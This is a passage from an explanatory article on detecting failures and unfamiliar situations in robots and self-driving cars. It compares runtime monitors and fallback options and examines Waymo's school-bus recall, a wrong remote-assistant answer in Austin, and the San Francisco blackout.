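| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 85% | 33% |
| Push a chair to a table (real) | 20 | 96% | 27% |
| Average | | 78% | 30% |

The best of the four earlier methods in the comparison averaged 69%. FIPER caught 92% of the failures on average, but also flagged 35% of the successful runs. These false alarms are a bigger problem when the robot rarely fails. If 30 of 100 runs fail, FIPER raises about 28 correct alarms and 25 false ones. If only one run in 100 fails, fewer than 3% of its alarms are correct.

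Römer and colleagues measured alarm times from the start of the run and included only failures that FIPER caught. They do not report how many seconds of warning that left before something went wrong. If a robot dropped a block a quarter of the way through a run and the alarm came slightly later, FIPER would have detected the failure promptly but not predicted it. Some failures also give no early sign. When the researchers twisted the rope around its own axis, it looked normal until the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back towards its old shape.

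Results also depended on the window, the number of planning steps over which scores were combined. With a window of one step, FIPER's signals and an earlier score wrongly flagged most successful runs. When the researchers added up scores from the start of each run, accuracy could rise, but the alarms came much later. They suspect that such totals detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer, since a failing robot keeps going until time runs out. FIPER's best windows, however, covered 25 and 50 planning steps, and a chair-pushing run could last at most 22, so on that task the window covered the entire run so far.

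FIPER's best results came from a threshold that changes from step to step and has no conformal guarantee. A different type of threshold, which is conformal, also gave 78% accuracy but a different mix of errors. With it, FIPER caught 72% of the failures, flagged 16% of the successful runs and raised its alarms later, on average at 47% of the maximum run length. Even 16% is above the 1% to 10% limits the researchers had set. They attribute this to the unfamiliar conditions in the tests, which the guarantee does not cover.

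The 78% may be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the window and threshold type that did best across the same five tasks, although they gave the competing methods the same advantage. FIPER monitored only policies trained for a single task. Generating many plans at every step could also overload a small robot's computer.

### Monitors for robots with many tasks

A monitor that bases its score only on familiar runs could raise a false alarm when a vision-language-action model receives an instruction the monitor has never encountered. *SAFE* (2025) addresses this by training its monitor on failures as well as successes. The monitor, also called SAFE, is a small network that reads the model's internal features and outputs a failure score. The researchers had noticed that when a model was failing, these features moved into much the same region, even on different tasks. In one run,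 the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which uses data only from successful runs. One of its best scores for measuring unfamiliarity, logpZO, relies on a network that learns to turn random noise into the features of familiar images. The monitor runs this process backwards on the features of a new image. Familiar features should turn back into ordinary noise, while unfamiliar ones should produce noise with extreme values.

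*SAFE* compares these methods and several simpler scores on simulated tasks. Each number is the percent chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so guessing would give 50.

| Score | Tasks used for training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a movement token | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |
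| Distance to nearest examples | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| SAFE | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The token score applies to only two of the four combinations of model and benchmark, so its average is not fully comparable. On tasks that had supplied training runs, SAFE was no better than measuring the distance to the nearest examples. It did better on new tasks, where most of the distance scores lost more accuracy. The exception was one of the models, π0-FAST, where plain distance scored 84.6 on new tasks and this version of SAFE scored 80.4.

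SAFE's main drawback is that it requires collecting failed runs. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot may break things or hurt someone. FIPER and FAIL-Detect do not need failed runs, but they have no examples of harmless novelty to learn from.

FAIL-Detect reports an average accuracy of about 76% in simulation, using the best score for each case. When Römer and colleagues tried logpZO on their five tasks, it averaged 69%. Different tasks could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that either result is wrong.

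The strongest recent result comes from *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), which estimates how uncertain a pretrained policy is about its movements. On nine simulated tasks with the policy π0.5, it was 79.4% accurate, better than every method it was compared with, and on average it raised its alarms 47% of the way through the longest allowed run. On a second set of tasks, it only matched the best competing method. Its 79.4% can't be compared directly with FIPER's 78%, because the robots and tasks were different. The tasks were chosen because the policy succeeded on them between 30% and 70% of the time, and even with failures that common, about a fifth of the judgments were wrong on average.

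### Odd combinations of familiar things

The pickup in Phoenix might have passed several of these tests. A recognizer could have labeled both the pickup and the tow truck with high confidence, and each may have looked much like vehicles in the training data, but the way they were connected was unusual. Models trained on large amounts of text and images may help here, because that data contains much information about which things usually go together.

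One approach compares whole scenes as vectors, much as vision-language recognizers compare images with names. Hodge and colleagues describe a monitor by Greer and Trivedi that groups known driving scenes using CLIP, a vision-language model, and flags any new image outside every group. Engineers can also describe normal conditions in words, such as "clear, bright, and open roads", and have the monitor flag scenes that do not fit. This takes little more computation than the distance scores above, but like them, it will miss a pickup at an odd angle if the pickup barely changes the vector.

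Another approach is to describe the scene in words and ask a language model whether anything about it is unusual. The description has to include how the objects are related, because a list such as "tow truck, pickup" would not help. It should state that the pickup is attached to the truck, faces backwards and sticks out into the next lane. The model could then infer that the pickup will not drive off in the direction it faces. AESOP, a system by Sinha and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It compares the current situation with earlier experience and, if the situation is unusual, uses a language model to choose a response.

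There is little measured evidence that this works for odd combinations. Hodge and colleagues cite a study by Fort and colleagues in which CLIP was over 90% accurate at detecting unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. However, Fort's team gave CLIP the names of the unfamiliar categories, which an engineer can't do for something nobody has thought of. The images also showed new categories of object, not familiar objects in strange arrangements. In the earlier test of counterintuitive objects, all three models got most of the questions wrong, although newer models may do better.

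Large models may also have seen the supposedly novel test images during training, which would inflate their scores. According to Hodge and colleagues, the accuracy of such models can collapse with slight noise or a small change of setting.

There is even less evidence on delay. Hodge and colleagues give no accuracy or response time for AESOP and note that very few detection papers report running times. Römer and colleagues excluded vision-language monitors from their comparison, considering them inherently slow and able to raise an alarm only after an error is visible. *SAFE* also describes the extra computation as a significant burden for real-time control.

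How much a delay matters depends on the robot. If a model took two seconds to answer, a car at 65 mph would travel 58 meters in that time, about its stopping distance. A household robot could wait for the answer before picking up an odd object. Even on the road, a slow answer can be useful if the scene lasts, as in Phoenix, where several minutes passed between the two collisions.

### What a detector adds to a safety argument

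Companies that build safety-critical machines often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument depends on certain conditions, such as the roads and weather in an automated vehicle's operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues point out that the argument's claims no longer hold once the machine leaves those conditions, and that this can be hard to notice. A detector can therefore provide evidence that the machine is still within them.

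Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also help before the robot goes into service. Engineers can use detection scores to find gaps in the training data, or situations that the robot is meant to handle but the model has not learned. If a delivery robot's detector keeps flagging wet cobblestones, the engineers can collect more images of them or keep the robot off such streets. They can also make the detector's performance a condition for releasing the software. After deployment, they can learn from a log of alarms that the robot's surroundings have changed and that the safety case needs revision.

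Detecting unfamiliar inputs works only if the requirement is specific. Hodge and colleagues recommend a target such as a false-alarm rate of X% while catching Y% of unfamiliar inputs, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The numbers should depend on the harm each error can cause. Missing a real danger is usually worse than a false alarm, but a robot that stops constantly is of little use, and its operators may stop trusting the alarms. The detector also needs a maximum response time, because the alarm must come early enough to prevent a collision.

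Hodge and colleagues criticize researchers who treat detection accuracy as a measure of safety, and note that a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers chose. If they tested a warehouse robot's detector on photographs of animals, a high score would be weak evidence that it can flag a worker crawling along an aisle as unfamiliar.

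Engineers preparing a safety case also have to consider whether the detector can fail together with the model it monitors. The softmax maximum and the energy score are computed from the classifier's own output, so an error in the classifier can distort them too. A separate model gives more independent evidence, but the evidence is less independent if both models were trained on the same images, because they may then have the same gaps.

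## What the robot does once it is unsure

An alarm from a runtime monitor helps only if the robot has a fallback, the engineering term for something safer to do than carry on. The robot can slow down, stop, move aside, hand control to a simpler program or ask a person. Its operator can also keep it away from conditions it handles badly. Most of these options still require the robot to recognize something correctly when its recognition is already in doubt.

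### Stopping an arm, a car and a drone

For a robot arm, freezing is usually the best choice. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and brakes evenly in 0.3 seconds travels another 15 cm, and can then hold still for hours until somebody checks it. Engineers still have to decide what the arm should do while it is frozen. An arm without brakes sags under its own weight when the motors lose power. If the gripper opens, it drops whatever it was holding, and if it stays closed, it may keep pinching somebody, as the chess robot did in Moscow.

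A car can stop too, but other traffic keeps moving. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane and the driver behind it is going 65 mph, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². That driver covers 44 meters before braking and 60 meters while braking, so they have to notice the stopped car from more than 100 meters away. On a 25 mph street, 26 meters would be enough.

A drone can't safely switch off in mid-air. If its motors stop at a height of 30 meters, it hits the ground about two and a half seconds later at 24 m/s (54 mph), ignoring air resistance. A quadrotor can hover, unlike a fixed-wing drone, but hovering uses up its battery. With a tenth of a 25-minute charge left, it has two and a half minutes to wait for advice. It also has to measure its position to stay in place, so a drone that navigates by camera may drift if the camera triggered the alarm. Landing requires a clear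 patch of ground, which the drone has to recognize.

### What each fallback requires

| Fallback | What the robot still has to recognize | Time it takes | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Little except traffic close behind | Starts at once | When the robot continues into the hazard |
| Stop | Whether this is a safe place to stop | 0.3 seconds for the arm above, about 4 for a car at 65 mph | In fast traffic, or with somebody trapped |
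| Move aside | A free spot, a clear way there, and anyone beside or under the robot | Seconds to minutes | When somebody is in the way |
| Switch to a simpler controller | That the normal software has become unreliable | A fraction of a second | When the switch comes too late or both programs use the same bad data |
| Ask a person | That it needs help, and with what | Seconds, or much longer if many robots ask at once | When the answer is wrong or out of date |
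| Stay out | Nothing on the spot, if the operator has predicted the conditions | Happens before the trip | When the conditions arise during a trip |

Slowing down gives a robot more time and shortens the distance it needs to stop. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. But the robot still has to decide what to do next. The Waymo car that detected possibly impassable floodwater slowed and then drove on. Delay can also leave too little time for a fallback, as happened in Tempe when Uber's system suppressed braking.

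Of the robot's possible responses, moving aside depends most on its recognition. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which its software had chosen as the safer response. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately instead of pulling over. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. The child reported minor injuries. Blocking a city lane for a few minutes is a nuisance, but it seems worth it to have a person look before the car moves.

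A simpler controller does less than the normal software, and engineers can therefore test it more thoroughly. For example, a warehouse robot that steers with a learned policy could hand over to a program that brakes for anything a laser scanner measures ahead. The program has to take over early enough:

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the robot's speed, t is the time needed to raise the alarm and switch controllers, and a is the braking deceleration. At 2 m/s, with half a second to raise the alarm and switch, and braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 1 + 2 = 3 meters. If the alarm process starts 2.5 meters from the obstacle, the robot still hits it at 1 m/s, even though the simpler controller works perfectly. The scanner also matters, because a backup that relied on the same recognizer would miss the same obstacles.

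### Asking a person

Self-driving car companies employ remote assistants, who respond to a vehicle's requests for help or suggest a path. The most detailed public account of this work comes from a critic, US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that assistants generally give guidance, approvals or clarifications while the car's own software steers and brakes. Tesla is an exception, because its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

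All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of a fleet's safe driving depends on people, or whether a company has enough staff for a day when unusually many cars need help. The refusals don't show that the cars need help often.

The companies disclosed more about latency, the time a message takes to travel between car and assistant. The averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

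Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a limit for remote assistance. A remote driver has to correct the car continuously, whereas an assistant may need several seconds to study the video and decide, so another tenth of a second each way adds little. The larger risk is that the scene on the road changes in the meantime and the answer is out of date when it reaches the car.

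The companies reply that their cars can perform all driving tasks safely without assistance, and that the software ignores dangerous or outdated advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", and Waymo wrote that its software can reject suggestions. Several companies added that a car that can't reach an assistant in time will often seek a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without the guidance it was waiting for.

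Assistants are also useful because people can interpret many scenes that software has never encountered, as Cruise's remote operators did when they heard the bumps, and because stopping to ask for help is more cautious than guessing. Safety then depends on the assistant's answer and on what the car does with it.

### The school-bus recall

All 50 US states require drivers to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a sign on its side) extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a violation. A Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a bus while students were getting off.

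Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles with NHTSA on 10 December. According to the filing, some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then proceeded while its signals were still active. Waymo had designed its software to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way.

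According to the filing, the behavior first appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. In some encounters with stopped school buses, the software then wrongly concluded that it was in the way, and an existing courtesy rule about priority vehicles led it to pass the bus.

The software had recognized a reason to stop, but it drove on too soon. Waymo's car at the police-directed intersection made a similar mistake when it lost sight of the officer. Designers have to specify when a fallback ends as carefully as when it begins. For a school bus, the law clearly requires the car to wait until the signals are off.

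Waymo identified the fault in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo linked the fault to no collisions and to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

The violations continued after Waymo said it had updated the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin Independent School District in Texas told NHTSA of five incidents in November. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until the 17th. But the installation was complete by 1 December, when another Waymo passed a school bus. The district's police chief said the bus had been showing its signals for nearly a full minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating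 Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January.

Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and that the November update had made them better than human drivers at this. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that the cars' record was dramatically worse than that of human drivers, perhaps by a factor of ten. Waymo published no figures with its statement, and Koopman calls his estimate a back-of-the-envelope analysis. A proper comparison would need the number of violations per encounter for both the cars and human drivers.

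### A wrong answer in Austin

One of the Austin incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it from video. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street is undivided and has two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

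While the Waymo waited, three passenger cars passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

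The software had stopped the car and sent the assistant the right question. The failure was in the assistant's answer, "No", which the NTSB has not explained. The video may have been unclear or delayed, or the passing cars may have misled the assistant. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driver's license. A missing license seems an unlikely explanation, because Waymo told the office that the assistants who needed only a local license were the overseas ones, and this assistant was in Michigan.

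The case also shows a weakness in the companies' assurance that software rejects bad advice. A car can reject an instruction to drive on if its sensors show a wall ahead. But it asks about a school bus because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

It could still treat the answer as evidence instead of as a command. Let p be the probability, by the software's own estimate, that the signals are active, and let e be the chance that an assistant answers wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

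P = p·e / (p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e))

If p is 90% and assistants are wrong 2% of the time, P is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. That risk is far too high when the alternative is to wait for the bus to leave. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce P to about 0.4% if the two people's errors were independent, which they might not be if both looked at the same blurred image. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an assistant's answer.

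The NTSB released these findings in March 2026 as preliminary. Its investigation was still open in September, without a probable cause.

### Did the recall work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. According to the query, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

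Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which is based on a full reading of the filing, reports that NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin. Without the total, "a majority" is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy date, and the period since then has been much longer. If the fix had cut incidents by 60%, from ten a month to four, there would have been 20 in the two months before it and 32 in the eight school months after it, so most would still have come after the fix.

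The later incidents may also have other causes. In the January case, the car waited for an assistant's answer and acted on it. Correcting the priority-vehicle rule would not have changed that answer. The recall could therefore have fixed the defect it described and still left cars passing school buses.

Waymo's defense also has gaps. The company told Reuters, in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it had received no citations since March 2026, but part of that period was the summer vacation, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on somebody recording the violation. Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin because the buses there have automatic enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

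### When the whole fleet needs help

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo had prepared its software for dark traffic lights, which the cars treat as four-way stops. In some cases a car also sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it may cross. For the first few hours this caused no notable problems. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and began to park its cars or call them back.

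The fleet logged 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and, by the commission's definition, could not proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that not all of these stops involved crossing at dark traffic lights, and that some cars may not have needed help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff retrieved the rest. The company knew of two cars that first responders had to move. It gave no durations beyond the two-minute minimum and said it could not speculate about the first responders' experience, so the filing is a poor guide to how much the cars got in the way.

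A simple model shows how such a queue forms. Suppose 800 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer. Ten assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so they are busy two thirds of the time. If the traffic lights then go out and every moving car sends a request every ten minutes, the queue grows until 600 cars are waiting. At that point the 200 cars still moving send 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the assistants can answer, and each car waits half an hour for an answer.

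Before the power failure, the ten assistants would have looked like plenty. If cars request help independently, at an average of 800 requests an hour, the hourly number varies by about √800, or 28. The assistants had spare capacity for another 400, which is 14 times that variation, so independent requests would practically never exceed it. During the power failure the requests weren't independent, because the same event led hundreds of cars to send the same question. A fallback with enough capacity for isolated surprises can therefore fail when one event affects the whole fleet.

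The waiting cars can make the problem worse by causing traffic jams, which create new situations in which other cars need help. The same event can also disable part of the fallback. Waymo had started bringing cars back to its depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. This makes sense when hundreds of cars send the same request, since staff can answer it once. But an error in a shared answer affects every car that receives it, whereas the wrong "No" in Austin affected one.

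Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules needed to address. The cars recognized most dark lights, and standing still is safer than driving blindly through an intersection. But a row of waiting cars would still be a safety problem if it blocked a fire engine.

### Staying out of the conditions

An operator can also narrow the operational design domain so that the robot never encounters the conditions it handles badly. This works even before anyone knows what caused an error. For example, a robotaxi kept in its depot at 8 am, when school buses are running, can't pass one.

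In a letter of 20 November 2025, the Austin school district called on Waymo to stop operating during bus hours until its cars reliably obeyed the law. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 am and 3 to 7 pm. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had complied. The district says the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

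Complying with the request would have suspended Waymo's service for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo responded to the investigation by citing its overall record, which it says includes twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. By that reasoning, a suspension would move passengers into more dangerous cars. The argument has some merit, but, as with freeways, the overall record doesn't show how safe the cars were around school buses. Koopman mentions narrower options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online tracking software to avoid buses. Routing around buses would interrupt far less service than a full suspension.

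Waymo has accepted or imposed broader restrictions elsewhere, including a halt to freeway rides after California's ban in November 2026. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the halt covered all five markets where Waymo offered them, and that the company gave no end date and continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing the freeways could significantly change the cars' routes and the length and cost of rides. Passengers who keep using the service spend more time on city streets, where the cars have more pedestrians and cyclists to avoid.

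As with floods, a restriction only helps against conditions the operator can predict, such as school hours. A power failure can begin when hundreds of cars are already on the road, and those cars then need one of the other fallbacks.

Good evidence for lifting a restriction is also hard to get. According to CBS News, California wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Ordinary test driving produces this evidence slowly. If p is the chance of a failure per trip, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n is about 3/p. If one freeway trip in 50,000 had ended in a closed lane, Waymo would need about 150,000 trips without another such failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Deliberately driving past closures produces evidence much faster, but mainly about the kinds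 of closure that the testers choose.
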